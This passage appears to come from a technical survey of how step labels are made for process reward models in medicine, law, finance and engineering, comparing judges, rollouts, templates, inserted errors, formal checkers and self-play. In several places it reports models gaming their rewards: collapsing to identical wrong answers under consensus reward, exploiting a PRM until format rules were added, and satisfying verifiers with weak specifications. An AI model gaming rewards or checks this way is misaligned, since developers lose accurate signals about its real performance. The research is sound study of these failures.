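A judge model can't catch an error if it lacks the relevant knowledge, so Yun and colleagues gave theirs reference passages. For each medical question, a search program finds passages in clinical guidelines, textbooks, a clinical reference collection and a set of documents on rare diseases. Gemini 2.0 Flash then receives the passages, the question, the known answer and the trace, and labels every step 1 or 0. It keeps labelling after the first error, so it can also catch a dangerous exclusion later in the trace. Labelling traces for nearly 11,700 questions cost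 about $20. Yun and colleagues trained a PRM, an 8-billion-parameter Llama, on these labels. It also receives retrieved passages, both in training and in use.

In one of their examples, a patient has Graves' disease, a thyroid disorder that can affect the eyes. The first two steps of the trace correctly connect the symptoms to thyroid eye disease. Step 5 wrongly attributes the patient's double vision to an overactive sympathetic nervous system, when the real cause is an immune attack on the tissues around the eye. The trace ends in a wrong answer, and rollout labelling gave low scores even to the correct steps 1 and 2. The judge, whose prompt included a passage on the eye disease, passed steps 1 and 2 and failed steps 5 and 6, in line with the human annotators.

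Yun and colleagues also compared the labels with human ones on 180 steps. These came from 30 traces for six questions, three of them easy for the model that wrote the traces and three hard, meaning that it got them right less than 10% of the time. Two senior medical students labelled every step independently, and a physician with four years of experience reviewed their labels and settled disagreements. The correlations with these labels were:

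| Labels | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with retrieved documents | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Rollouts, soft label | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| Rollouts, hard label | 0.70 | 0.31 |

The drop on hard questions is expected: if continuations from a sound step succeed 10% of the time, all eight fail 43% of the time. For yes/no labels, a correlation is close to Cohen's kappa when both sides mark a similar share of steps as erroneous, so 0.71 would be respectable agreement. But the comparison covers only six questions, and steps within a trace are not independent, because annotators had to fail any step that relied on an earlier critical error. It is decent evidence that judges beat rollouts on hard medical questions, though much too small to establish how often the judge is right.

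The labelling method also affected how well the PRM chose between answers. Yun and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter Llama write 64 traces per question and used each PRM to pick one. Over seven medical tests, PRMs trained on rollout labels averaged 67.5% (hard labels) and 69.0% (soft labels), both below the 70.0% from a plain majority vote. The PRM trained on the judge's labels averaged 72.4%. A version without retrieval scored between the rollout PRMs and this one, so part of the gain came from replacing rollouts with a judge and part from the retrieved documents.

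The published labelling prompt describes the traces to the judge as "wrong solutions" and requires a 0 for any explanation that does not match the known answer. The paper prints no corresponding prompt for traces that end in the right answer, which matters to anyone copying the method because an error like the false exclusion is easiest to miss in those traces.

### Labels without an answer key

Much specialist work has no answer key, because a question about a contract clause or a treatment plan may have several defensible answers, or one that nobody has written down. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) therefore labels steps by consensus, though so far only in mathematics. One model, Qwen3-32B, checks each trace 16 times without seeing the answer, and each step gets the majority label.

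Rahman and colleagues labelled 788 steps themselves without looking at the synthetic labels. They agreed with 89% of the consensus labels, but with only 76% of the labels from a single check. Neither figure is corrected for chance agreement, but both cover the same steps, so the improvement from voting is probably real.

They also trained PRMs on each kind of label and tested them on ProcessBench, which reports F1, the harmonic mean of a PRM's accuracy at finding the first error in faulty traces and its accuracy at passing sound ones. The PRM trained on labels from a single check scored 63.9 when the judge didn't have the reference answer and 66.4 when it did. The PRM trained on labels from the 16-check vote, without the answer, scored 67.5. So a reference answer helps a judge, as Zeng and colleagues' experiment suggested, but in mathematics repeated checking helped slightly more. Rahman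 and colleagues explain that a reference answer anchors the judge, which then tends to pass flawed steps when the final answer is right and fail sound steps when it is wrong. For example, a judge told that the patient has an inferior myocardial infarction may be more likely to pass the flawed step 3 of the chest-pain trace.

Taking a majority vote over a model's repeated checks of a step removes occasional mistakes but reinforces consistent ones, because it pushes every label towards whatever the model usually outputs. Suppose each check is right with probability 0.7, independently of the others. A majority of 16 (with ties broken at random) is then right about 95% of the time. But if the model has learned something false, and each check catches the error with probability only 0.3, the majority is right about 5% of the time. For example, if the model has learned that a normal chest X-ray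 excludes dissection, 16 checks will produce a wrong label that looks confident because nearly all the checks agree.

The jump from 76% to 89% suggests that many of Qwen's errors in mathematics were slips. Errors in specialist fields are more likely to come from missing or outdated knowledge, which every check by the same model would share, although Rahman and colleagues' data can't test this. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn more generally, in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, that correlated errors become a bigger risk as training signals depend less on independent evidence. Checks by models from different developers might share fewer errors, but models trained on the same textbooks and websites could easily share a misconception.

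Rahman and colleagues found that agreement failed as a direct reward. They sampled 16 solutions to each problem and rewarded a model for matching the most common answer. At first the model improved about as fast as one trained on the true answers. After 150 training steps it collapsed, having learned to produce identical wrong answers, which earned the maximum reward. A PRM trained on the consensus labels gave a more stable reward, but only after they added format rules to stop models from exploiting it.

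Gadetsky and colleagues do without written verdicts altogether. Their unsupervised PRM learns from the probabilities that a language model gives to the symbols "+" and "−" after each step. The score for a first error at step j is:

score(j) = log P(− after step j) + Σ log P(+ after step t), summed over the steps t before j

Suppose the model gives "+" probabilities of 0.95, 0.95, 0.60, 0.90 and 0.95 after the five steps of the chest-pain trace. Without the logarithms, a first error at step 3 scores 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.40, or 0.36. No error at all scores the product of all five probabilities, or 0.46. Because 0.46 is the higher score, the trace is labelled sound despite the lower probability at step 3.

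Gadetsky and colleagues get more from such doubts by scoring many traces together. They put the marked traces into one long prompt, so that each serves as an example for those after it, and train the PRM to propose error positions that give the whole batch a high score. This raised F1 on ProcessBench's four test sets by 8.5 to 13.3 points over scoring each trace separately with the same model. They had to correct for a version of the consensus problem, in which the joint score could become falsely high when every trace in the batch had the same label, wherever the errors really were.

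### Comparing label sources in mathematics

ProcessBench can be used to compare PRMs trained on different kinds of labels. Ding and colleagues collected results for several, including Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (January 2025) and trained using both rollouts and labels from a much larger judge. Ding and colleagues also cite Zhang and colleagues as finding that rollout labels are noisy, and that using soft labels throughout adds noise and limits the benefit of more data. The four PRMs below all build on 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics models. The last column gives the share of problems solved when the PRM picks one of eight solutions.

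| Training labels | Training samples | F1 on ProcessBench | Picking from eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd data) | 445,000 | 28.9 | 68.3% |
| Human (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 69.3% |
| Rollouts cleaned with SCAN | 197,000 | 59.1 | 70.1% |
| Rollouts plus a large judge | 1,500,000 | 73.5 | 70.1% |

Plain rollout labels do worst by a wide margin. On Omni-MATH, the hardest of the four test sets, the PRM trained on them found the first error in only 4% of faulty solutions, while passing 95% of the sound ones. A PRM would behave this way if its training labels had marked most bad steps as correct.

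SCAN's lead over human labels comes entirely from the easier problems. It scored 80.9 on grade-school questions, compared with 68.2 for the PRM trained on human labels. It scored lower on Olympiad problems, 45.9 to 50.7, and the two were level on Omni-MATH. It also rejected about half of the sound solutions in those two harder sets, while the other PRM rejected about one in eight. If specialist questions resemble the harder sets, a PRM trained on cleaned rollouts would wrongly reject many sound solutions.

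The strongest PRM in the table relied on a large judge, but it also had almost six times as much data as the human-labelled one, so label quality doesn't explain all of its lead. Rahman and colleagues' consensus PRM scores 67.5 with only about 63,000 labelled traces and no human labels, though at 14 billion parameters it is twice the size of the models in the table. Gadetsky and colleagues' unsupervised PRM, which is the same size, averages about 48. Judges seem to be the better source of labels in mathematics, where the judging models are already strong. Their advantage in a specialist field would depend on how strong they are in that field.

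PRMs trained on labels from different sources score almost the same at picking answers, as the last column of the table shows. The best and worst differ by 1.8 points there, compared with 44.6 points at finding errors. In 2026, Gadetsky and colleagues got a similar result with ten PRMs on three mathematics tests. When the PRMs chose among eight solutions, all ten averaged between 60.0% and 60.8%, although perfect choices would have reached 69.1%. Their unsupervised PRM scored 60.1%, and one they trained on the same traces with human labels scored 60.0%.

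A PRM can therefore be useful for choosing answers but poor at finding errors. VersaPRM's gain in law and most of Med-PRM's results come from choosing answers, so they are weak evidence of whether the step labels are right. Of the two, only Med-PRM compared its labels with a physician's judgement, and only on 180 steps.

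## What can templates, inserted errors and automatic checkers supply?

Rollouts and model judges estimate whether a step is right, and both can be wrong in ways that are hard to spot. A developer can avoid estimating by having a program compute the correct steps, by inserting errors in known places, or by using software that can prove a step valid. These labels can be exact, but only for the parts of specialist work that someone has turned into rules.

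### Problems with blanks to fill

A template is a problem with some details left blank, plus a program that fills the blanks and computes every step of the solution. Take the dose of a drug that the kidneys remove from the blood. Physicians often estimate kidney function with the Cockcroft-Gault equation, which *MedCalc-R1* (2026), a project on medical arithmetic, gives as:

creatinine clearance = (140 − age) × weight × sex factor / (72 × creatinine)

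Creatinine is a waste product measured in the blood, here in mg/dL. Weight is in kilograms, the sex factor is 1 for men and 0.85 for women, and the result is in mL per minute. Suppose an invented drug has a dose of 500 mg twice a day if clearance is at least 50, and 250 mg twice a day if it is between 30 and 50. The template asks for the right dose and leaves age, sex, weight and creatinine blank. Here are its steps for a 65-year-old woman who weighs 60 kg, with only the creatinine changed:

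| Step | Creatinine 1.0 | Creatinine 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Subtract age from 140 | 75 | 75 |
| 2. Multiply by weight | 4,500 | 4,500 |
| 3. Multiply by sex factor | 3,825 | 3,825 |
| 4. Multiply creatinine by 72 | 72 | 86.4 |
| 5. Divide step 3 by step 4 | 53.1 mL/min | 44.3 mL/min |
| 6. Look up the dose | 500 mg twice a day | 250 mg twice a day |

The program can label a model's trace by comparing its values with these. If the model omits the sex factor, step 3 gives 4,500 and is labeled "erroneous". At a creatinine of 1.2, this error leads to a clearance of 52.1 and twice the correct dose. At 1.0, it leads to a clearance of 62.5 but still the correct dose, so a check of the final answer would miss it. The program can also generate a faulty trace by dropping the factor and recomputing the later steps.

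Finance suits templates because so much of it is arithmetic. *FinChain* (2025) pairs questions on tasks such as loan repayment with solutions in Python code. It covers 58 topics with five templates each, according to *LPDS* (2026), which reuses them. A model may merge or reorder steps, so *FinChain* matches the model's solution to the program's with dynamic time warping, a method for aligning two sequences of different lengths. *RusFinChain* (2026), a Russian counterpart, rejects model judges for this work because their verdicts vary and they have no true intermediate values to compare against. Medicine also has many suitable formulas. *MedCalc-Bench* (2024), a test of medical calculation, includes 55 calculators.

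Templates easily produce many problems. With 50 ages, 60 weights, two sexes and 25 creatinine values, the kidney template makes 150,000 problems, but they all teach the same six steps. A mistake in the template also affects every problem made from it. *FinChain* prompts a language model to write its templates, and running the code doesn't show that they are correct. If the kidney template left out the sex factor, the program would still run but would mark correct traces about women as erroneous. But a specialist who reads that one template can catch mistakes that would affect all 150,000 problems.

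Templates have a harder limitation, because much of the clinical judgement comes before the formula. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026) includes a model's calculation for a 51-year-old man whose creatinine was 1.0 at a clinic and 2.0 in an emergency department six days later. The model used the later value and got a clearance of 30.3. The earlier value would have given 60.6 and, under the invented rule above, twice the dose. A physician would also question whether the equation applies. It assumes a stable creatinine, and a level that doubles in six days suggests acute kidney injury, so the true clearance could be well below 30. A template that supplies "creatinine: 2.0" leaves out the steps of choosing a value and checking that the equation applies, so those steps can't be labelled.

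Even which weight to use can be a choice. A worked example in *Skill Retrieval Augmentation for Agentic AI* (2026) uses a woman's ideal weight of 52.4 kg because it is lower than her actual weight of 55 kg, which reduces her calculated clearance from 48.7 to 46.4. Whoever writes a template makes such choices once, and they apply to every patient generated from it.

### Inserting errors into clinical notes

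Most specialist writing doesn't come from a formula. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Process-Supervised Reward Models for Verifying Clinical Note Generation*, trained a PRM to check notes that a model writes from a conversation between a doctor and a patient. A note has no answer key, and it isn't obvious what counts as a step. The researchers kept to the "assessment and plan" section, which lists the patient's problems and what the doctor intends to do about them, and divided it with physicians' advice:

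- The description of each problem is a step.
- Each sentence under a problem is a step.
- A completeness step follows each problem, and another follows the last problem.
- A final step carries a label for the whole note.

The completeness steps let the PRM mark omissions. Without them, it could favour a short note that contains no false statements but omits half the plan.

Clinical experts who had reviewed model-written notes helped identify three common kinds of error. A factual inaccuracy misstates something from the conversation, such as a return visit in one month when the doctor said one week. A hallucination adds something nobody mentioned, such as a referral to a neurologist. An unhelpful sentence is vague or lacks a critical detail. Gemini Pro 1.5 wrote a pool of errors of each kind for each case, and physicians on the team inspected its output. The researchers swapped these errors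 at random into reference notes. They created a fourth kind, incompleteness, by deleting sentences or whole problems. This produced 9,680 corrupted notes from 1,272 conversations, averaging 4.8 errors per note.

Wang and colleagues also had Gemini paraphrase some of the correct sentences to vary the wording. The paraphrases should also make the PRM less likely to treat Gemini's style as a sign of an error.

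The labels for correct steps are less certain than those for inserted errors, because an earlier Gemini model wrote the reference notes used in training and every sentence in them counts as correct. The labels also measure whether a note matches the conversation, not whether the medicine is sound. If the doctor in the transcript forgot to ask about a drug allergy, a note that doesn't mention allergies would still count as complete.

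On 80 new conversations, the PRM picked the reference note over corrupted versions in 79 (98.8%). Gemini Pro 1.5, which wrote the errors, did so for 93.8%. A second test used notes without inserted errors. Physicians had chosen the best of three model-written notes for each of 80 conversations. The PRM agreed with their choice 56.2% of the time and Gemini 50.0%, a difference of five conversations, while guessing would give 33%. The PRM was also the best of 14 training variants on this same test, so its score probably overstates its accuracy.

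The two scores did not always rise together. One variant scored 97.5% on corrupted notes and 43.8% on physicians' preferences, while another scored 91.2% and 55.0%. The researchers ran a study with nine physicians to see which score mattered more in use. A clinical model generated 2,000 notes for each conversation, and different versions of the PRM each selected one. At least three physicians compared the selected notes without knowing which version had chosen them. The version that scored well on both tests clearly beat the one that scored poorly on both. When versions had similar scores on one test, a higher score on the other led to better selections, though the preference score seemed to matter more.

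This is good evidence that learning to detect inserted errors helps a PRM choose better notes. But the physicians compared the PRMs' picks with one another, and a win rate doesn't measure how many natural errors each PRM missed.

### Would it catch natural errors?

The 98.8% is weaker evidence about natural errors than it looks, partly because the corrupted notes contained so many errors. Suppose a PRM misses one inserted error in four. If its misses are independent, it will catch at least one error in a note with five of them 99.9% of the time. But a good note may well have only one error, which the PRM will miss a quarter of the time.

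Inserted errors may also be easier to spot than a model's own. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*, call errors made by altering finished solutions "artificial and unnatural". A sentence swapped in at random can clash with the text around it, whereas a model tends to build on its own mistakes. In the chest-pain trace, someone might insert an error by changing the ECG leads in step 2. The new leads would contradict the question and step 4, so a PRM could catch the error by comparing sentences. The trace's original error, the claim that a normal X-ray rules out aortic dissection, contradicts nothing else in the trace, so catching it requires medical knowledge.

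Better ways of inserting errors can close some of this gap. A template program can recompute the later steps to fit the error, and a specialist can supply mistakes that people and models actually make, as Wang and colleagues' experts did. But a PRM that does well on inserted errors still needs a test on natural ones. This also applies to a PRM that does well on MedPRMBench, a medical benchmark for PRMs, because its errors are inserted too.

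### When inserted errors added little

Zeng and colleagues tried inserting errors while building VersaPRM, their PRM for 14 subjects, and found no significant improvement. They gave Llama-3.1-70B traces that their judge had passed and asked it to rewrite one step to contain a believable error. To vary the errors, each prompt offered two of five types at random: a contradiction of earlier steps, irrelevant information, a false fact, a false assumption, or a misreading of the question. This produced 73,829 erroneous steps. However, an appendix reports some extra benefit for weighted voting in the subjects furthest from mathematics, including law and health.

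The most likely explanation is that the training data already contained plenty of natural errors. The judge had found errors in more than half of the traces, and these came from the same small Llama model that wrote the test traces, so they resembled the errors the PRM was tested on. For Wang and colleagues, insertion was the only source of labelled errors. The two results are compatible if inserted errors are useful when a developer has nothing better but add little when natural ones are available.

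However, the experiment doesn't settle this. Zeng and colleagues judged the PRM by how well it picked answers, which is a poor guide to how well it finds errors. Also, some of the rewritten steps may not have been wrong. Inserting an error gives a known label only if the change makes the step false, and a model told to be subtle may change "aortic dissection is less likely" to "aortic dissection is unlikely", which a physician might accept.

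### Steps that software can prove

Formal tools can label natural errors exactly if the reasoning is in a formal language. Kamoi and colleagues' method, FoVer, uses the logic solver Z3 and the mathematical proof checker Isabelle. A model writes a solution in the tool's notation, and the tool tests each step separately.

Here is one of their examples with legal content added. The premises are that a signed contract is binding, that a binding contract is enforceable, and that this contract is signed. A model reasons:

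1. The contract is signed, and signed contracts are binding, so it is binding.
2. The contract is binding, and signed contracts are binding, so it is enforceable.

The solver tests a step by searching for a situation in which everything the step relies on is true but its conclusion is false. It finds none for step 1, so that step is correct. It does find one for step 2, because nothing cited in that step connects "binding" to "enforceable". The model cited the wrong rule, so the solver marks step 2 erroneous even though its conclusion is true. Rollout labelling would probably pass this step because the answer is already right.

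Kamoi and colleagues labelled 40,000 steps this way, half from logic problems and half from proofs of answers to school mathematics problems. Half of the steps contained errors, all made by the models themselves. The labelling needed no human annotators and no further calls to a language model. The earlier *Process-Driven Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2024) did something similar with another proof language, taking its step labels from where the code first failed to compile.

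The resulting PRMs also got better at finding errors in informal mathematics, so at least some of what they learned from formal logic carried over. On ProcessBench, the set of mathematics traces with human labels, the chance that a PRM scored a random correct step above a random erroneous one rose from 67% to 77% for a Llama model and from 76% to 86% for a Qwen model.

There is little sign that training on formal data helps with specialist knowledge. The closest test used college-level questions with the mathematics removed, and the PRMs chose among seven answers to each question. Training on the formal data lowered accuracy from 56.8% to 54.8% with the Llama model and raised it from 58.0% to 60.4% with the Qwen model. These are differences of five and six questions in 250, and neither was statistically significant. This is to be expected, because logic puzzles can teach a PRM to recognize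 that a conclusion doesn't follow, but they can't teach it specialist facts such as what a chest X-ray can miss.

The training can also make a PRM too strict. In one example, the Llama PRM lowered its score for a step from 1.00 to 0.68, apparently because the step rounded 5.444… to 5.44. This kind of rounding is acceptable in medicine, where a physician would readily round a creatinine clearance of 44.3 to 44.

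### Partial checks in engineering and finance

Engineering has good automatic tests, but many work only on a finished design. *StepPRM-RTL* (Vijayaraghavan, Nitsure and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in digital hardware, where engineers describe circuits in code. A simulator can test a complete circuit, but it can't run a two-bit counter when the code so far only declares the counter's inputs and outputs.

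Each step in their data pairs a short explanation with a change to the code. To judge steps in an unfinished design, the researchers compared them with a reference solution. The PRM learned to prefer each reference step to a mutated or poor alternative, which is another form of error insertion. It also learned to predict a target score:

target = α × (1 if the step comes from the reference, otherwise 0) + (1 − α) × similarity

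Similarity measures how closely the structure of the code so far matches that of the finished reference, and α sets the balance between the two parts. With α at 0.5, a reference step with a similarity of 0.6 gets 0.8, while an equally sound step from a different design, with a similarity of 0.4, gets 0.2. The researchers found that too much weight on similarity could penalise "creative yet correct steps".

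A few of the checks on partial code are exact. During the search for new solutions, a program discards branches with faults such as undeclared signals or loops that would make the circuit unstable. These checks catch malformed code but don't show that a design decision was good.

Even with these imperfect labels, adding the PRM to the final tests raised the share of designs that passed their tests at the first attempt from 78.1% to 85.7% in one hardware language and from 70.9% to 78.6% in another. The reasoning also improved according to a model judge, but passing a simulator's tests is firmer evidence.

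In *Fin-PRM*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue that developers can verify many steps in financial reasoning, including calculations, deductions from rules and statements of fact. They labelled 3,000 traces for questions from a Chinese financial benchmark that comes with expert-written explanations. They used a model to extract definitions from those explanations and build a knowledge base, so the labels draw on specialists' knowledge. But they check each step's "accuracy" by prompting Qwen3-235B to judge whether the step is sound and agrees with the experts' material. The only mechanical check in the labelling is whether a final answer matches the key.

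Each step gets three scores between 0 and 1: the share of eight rollouts that reach the right answer, a quality score from the judge, and the accuracy score. The label is based on an average that gives more weight to the higher scores, and a step passes if this average exceeds 0.5. If a step misdefines a financial ratio but all eight rollouts still reach the right answer, it could score 1.0 for rollouts, 0.9 for quality and 0.5 for accuracy (sound reasoning, false fact). The average would be 0.84, and the step would be labeled "correct". Even with an accuracy score of zero, the average would be 0.80. A false statement of fact therefore can't fail a step by itself, even though the labels are meant to catch such statements.

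Zhu and colleagues tested the PRM by using it to choose traces for training another model. That model answered 58.2% of the benchmark's questions correctly, compared with 43.8% when trained on randomly chosen traces. Training on traces chosen by a mathematics PRM of similar size gave 56.5%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on financial labels. In reinforcement learning, using the financial PRM produced a score 3.3 points higher than rewarding correct answers alone. All of these scores measure the accuracy of answers rather than of individual steps.

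### What the checkers leave out

A programmed check has an advantage over a PRM, which *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes as a learned model that can be gamed. But a program checks only what someone wrote into it. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) warns that models can satisfy a formal verifier with specifications too weak to capture what the user wanted. For instance, a check that requires only that a dose be a positive number would accept a fatal dose.

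Formal tools also do not check whether their premises are true. If Z3 is given the rule "if the chest X-ray is normal, there is no dissection" and the fact that this man's X-ray is normal, it will certify step 3 of the chest-pain trace, because the deduction is valid even though the rule is false. Someone who knows medicine has to reject the rule before the solver runs.

Omissions are difficult to detect because a checker needs a list of what should be there. Wang and colleagues could label a missing MRI scan because they had a reference note that included it. For a new patient with no reference note, deciding that a plan lacks a scan takes a specialist's judgement. So does noticing that a contract lacks a clause on who pays if the goods arrive damaged, since every clause that is present may be valid.

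Automatic checkers can also miss errors of relevance. A lawyer's argument can quote a statute accurately and draw a valid conclusion from it even though a different statute governs the case. A program can confirm the quotation and a solver can confirm the deduction, but neither can detect that the statute doesn't apply unless someone has already formalised the rules for which law applies when.

Weighing evidence is probably the hardest to reduce to rules. Given the right numbers, a program can calculate how far a normal X-ray lowers the probability of dissection, but a physician has to decide which numbers fit this patient and whether the remaining risk is low enough to give him a clot-dissolving drug.

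## Can a model produce its own step data through self-play?

In self-training, a model learns from its own attempts. It writes several traces for each question, a check selects or scores them, and the model trains on the result before trying again. In self-play, the model also has a second role, usually writing the questions. If the check is sound, either method could produce step data for medicine or law without a specialist, the stronger model that distillation needs, or the hand-written rules that templates need.

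### From STaR to self-play

STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner, 2022) was an early version of this approach. The model attempts problems with known answers and trains on the traces that succeed. When it can't solve a problem, it is shown the answer and writes a plausible trace leading to it, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains. This step has the same weakness as showing a teacher the answer.

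STaR needs people to supply the questions and answers. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) removes the need for both by having one model propose coding tasks and solve them. In the simplest kind of task, the proposer writes a program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. The solver gets the program and the input and must predict the output. In other tasks, the solver must work out a missing input or program. Python checks the result.

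The solver earns a reward for a correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on how often the solver succeeds:

reward = 0 if the solver always or never succeeds, otherwise 1 − success rate

The proposer receives a reward of 0.75 for a task that the solver gets right in two of eight attempts, and 0.25 for one it gets right in six. It therefore learns to write tasks that are hard but possible. Training on these tasks also raised the average mathematics scores of two 7-billion-parameter models by 10.9 and 15.2 points. The "zero" in the name means that the training uses no human-written examples, but Python still supplies a correct answer to every task.

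Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, did without Python as well. They start with two copies of the same model, a Challenger that writes mathematics problems and a Solver that answers each one ten times. The Solver's most common answer becomes the label. If p is the share of answers that match it, the Challenger's reward is:

reward = 1 − 2 × |p − ½|

The Challenger's reward is highest when half of the Solver's answers agree, and falls when a problem resembles others in the same batch. The Solver then trains on problems where three to seven of its ten answers agreed, and earns a reward for giving the majority answer.

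Nothing outside the model confirms these answers, yet the method worked for a while. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's score rose from 42.6% to 49.9% across seven mathematics tests and from 26.3% to 31.2% across three broader ones. Absolute Zero reached 46.4% and 29.3% in the same comparison.

### Growing traces from medical exam questions

In medicine, Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *MedS3*, kept the answer keys and had the model produce everything else. They took about 8,000 questions from 16 public medical datasets. An earlier version of *MedS3* (2025) drew 500 at random from each, while the final version favours questions that the model often gets wrong. The model, Llama-3.1-8B, then builds its own training data:

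1. It writes several possible first steps for a question, then several continuations of those, which produces a tree of traces. A program chooses which step to extend next, favouring steps that look promising or that it has rarely tried.
2. After each new step, the model answers the question directly several times, from 15 times after the first step down to three after the fifth. A rule compares these answers with the key, and the share that match becomes the step's value. The program later adjusts this value using the values of the steps that follow.
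3. The search usually stops once the tree contains more than three correct traces.
4. The model trains on the correct traces, and the whole process repeats with the improved model.
5. After the second round, the model also trains on pairs of partial traces, learning to prefer the one with the higher value. The researchers train a PRM on step labels from the same trees.

Ordinary rollout labels look only forward, from a step to the answer. Jiang and colleagues also look back. If a step's value is at least as high as the previous step's, it counts as correct as long as its value is above zero. If the value has dropped, the program computes:

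adjusted value = value of this step − max(0, value of previous step − value of next step)

A step is labeled correct only if its adjusted value is above zero. Suppose three successive steps have values of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2. The middle step's adjusted value is 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3, so it is labeled erroneous, although it would be correct under hard rollout labeling. If the third value were 0.9, the middle step would be labeled correct because the model recovered from the dip. Jiang and colleagues call these labels "soft" because they start from graded values, though the formula rounds each one to 0 or 1.

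The backward look can catch a misleading step in a trace that ends correctly, but only if the step made the right answer less likely. Step 3 of the chest-pain trace would probably still pass, because wrongly ruling out dissection makes the answer in the key more likely.

The gains on answers were large:

| Version of the 8B model | Average over 11 tests |
|---|---|
| Before self-training | 59.0% |
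| After the first round | 62.7% |
| After the second round, correct traces only | 64.6% |
| With preference training added | 68.4% |
| With a PRM trained on forward-only labels | 70.0% |
| With a PRM trained on the two-sided labels | 73.1% |

GPT-4o-mini averaged 66.5%, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 got 64.5%, and the best of the small medical models got 60.4%. These models answered each question once, while the PRM chose from 32 answers, so the fairer figure for MedS3 is 68.4%, which is still the highest.

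Even that lead depends on the choice of tests. The self-trained model had been trained on the same kinds of task, and two of the eleven tests account for half of its 9.4-point gain over the original Llama. One is a diagnosis test, on which its score rose from 19.0% to 53.6%. The other covers drug doses and, judging by the scores, has only 23 questions. On MedQA, the licensing-exam test, it scored 67.1%, compared with 70.9% for UltraMedical, a model of the same size trained with a proprietary teacher model. Jiang and colleagues also found distillation more data-efficient on exam questions, but worse on clinical tasks.

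In the ablations, two-sided labels added 3.1 points over forward-only ones, so the labelling formula matters. But the gain is in choosing answers, which is weak evidence about the steps. GPT-4o rated MedS3's reasoning above that of three other models trained on synthetic data, but no specialist's rating supports this.

### What anchors MedGR2's loop?

In *MedGR2*, Zhi, Guo and Li (2025) try to improve the model that generates the data and the model that scores it together. Gemini 2.0 Flash writes questions and reasoned answers about medical images. A reward model scores each example from −6 to 10, and a 7-billion-parameter vision model trains on those above a threshold, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. The vision model's outputs provide new comparisons for retraining the reward model, and the best examples can be used to fine-tune the generator. Zhi and colleagues ran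 three cycles of about 50,000 examples each.

If both the generator and the reward model accept a false belief, each cycle could strengthen it. Three things might prevent this.

Reports written by radiologists receive the top score in the reward model's training data. The same reports score 6 with a few words replaced by synonyms and 0 with phrases deleted at random. Irrelevant or hallucinated text scores −6. These examples teach the reward model to recognise intact, relevant reports. The error that matters most is a false finding in a fluent report. Only the lowest grade could include such reports, and a well-written one may look more like the radiologists' originals than like the damaged copies.

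The second anchor is 2,000 preference pairs from another model, GPT-4o. The third is a check on the final answer, which makes up 20% of the weighting in reinforcement learning. But when Gemini generates a question, it also generates the reference answer, so a match doesn't show that a radiologist would agree.

The trained model scored 87.5% overall on OmniMedVQA, a test of questions about medical images. The reward model clearly helped, since training on the 2,000 examples it scored highest gave 84.6%, better than training on 11,000 unfiltered ones. But the overall score overstates the model's performance. The plain average of its results for the eight image types is 79.5%. The same average for HuatuoGPT-34B, an earlier medical model, is 76.2%, so the lead is about three points instead of eleven.

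It is also unclear how much of the result came from generated data. Zhi and colleagues describe the first training stage as using only generated data, but also say they trained all the fine-tuned models on the benchmark's own training set. They compare training stages and amounts of data, but not successive cycles of the loop, so the results don't show whether the loop became more or less accurate about medicine as it ran.

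### What can an outside check confirm?

Training on its own traces can help a model apply what it has already learned more reliably. Correcting something it has learned wrongly usually requires outside information, which in self-play has to come from the check on those traces. How much information the check can add depends on the task.

Code is the best case for generating step data through self-play. Running a program in Python shows what it does regardless of what the model predicts, so the result can correct even an error that the model makes every time.

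An exam key provides less because it checks the final answer but not the reasoning. Suppose the model believes that a normal chest X-ray excludes dissection. Training will penalise traces that rely on this belief when the correct answer is dissection, but reward them when it is a heart attack. Self-training on exams can therefore correct a false belief only if the belief leads to wrong answers on enough questions.

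Open-ended clinical questions have no answer key. Suppose a man writes that he has had heartburn for two months and that meat sometimes sticks in his throat. The heartburn may be harmless, but trouble swallowing can be a sign of cancer and needs prompt investigation. If the model writes 16 replies and 14 recommend antacids, their agreement is no evidence that antacids are enough. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that R-Zero depends on tasks with objectively correct answers.

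*J-Zero* (2026) attempts to fill the gap by adding a judge to the challenger and solver, but a judge that shares the solver's misconception would reward the antacid replies. *Dr. Zero* (2026) reports that existing self-evolving methods often do poorly on open-domain questions, and trains a model that can search for information. Searching brings in an outside source, but someone still has to check that the source is sound and applies to the patient.

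### When a common error wins the vote

Majority vote is attractive as a training reward because it needs no key. But it rewards the most common answer, whether or not it is right. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* proves that, for a single question, this kind of training pushes the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1. (*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) calls the result reward hacking when that answer is wrong.)

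Suppose a model gives a common wrong answer 50% of the time, the right answer 40% of the time and other answers 10% of the time. Assume for simplicity that each round of training doubles the odds of the rewarded answer.

| Round | Wrong answer | Right answer, rewarding the majority | Right answer, rewarding the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 67% | 27% | 57% |
| 2 | 80% | 16% | 73% |
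| 3 | 89% | 9% | 84% |

The second column shows the wrong answer's share when training rewards the majority. The model's agreement with itself rises from 50% to 89% while its accuracy falls from 40% to 9%. A developer who tracked only the reward would think training was going well.

Something similar happens in practice. Huang and colleagues found that the accuracy of R-Zero's labels, measured against GPT-4o's answers, fell from 79% to 63% over three rounds as the problems got harder. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) reports a fall from 83% to 65% over five rounds of a similar method, measured against human-verified answers. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that majority-vote training led to sharp declines on several models in a mathematics experiment.

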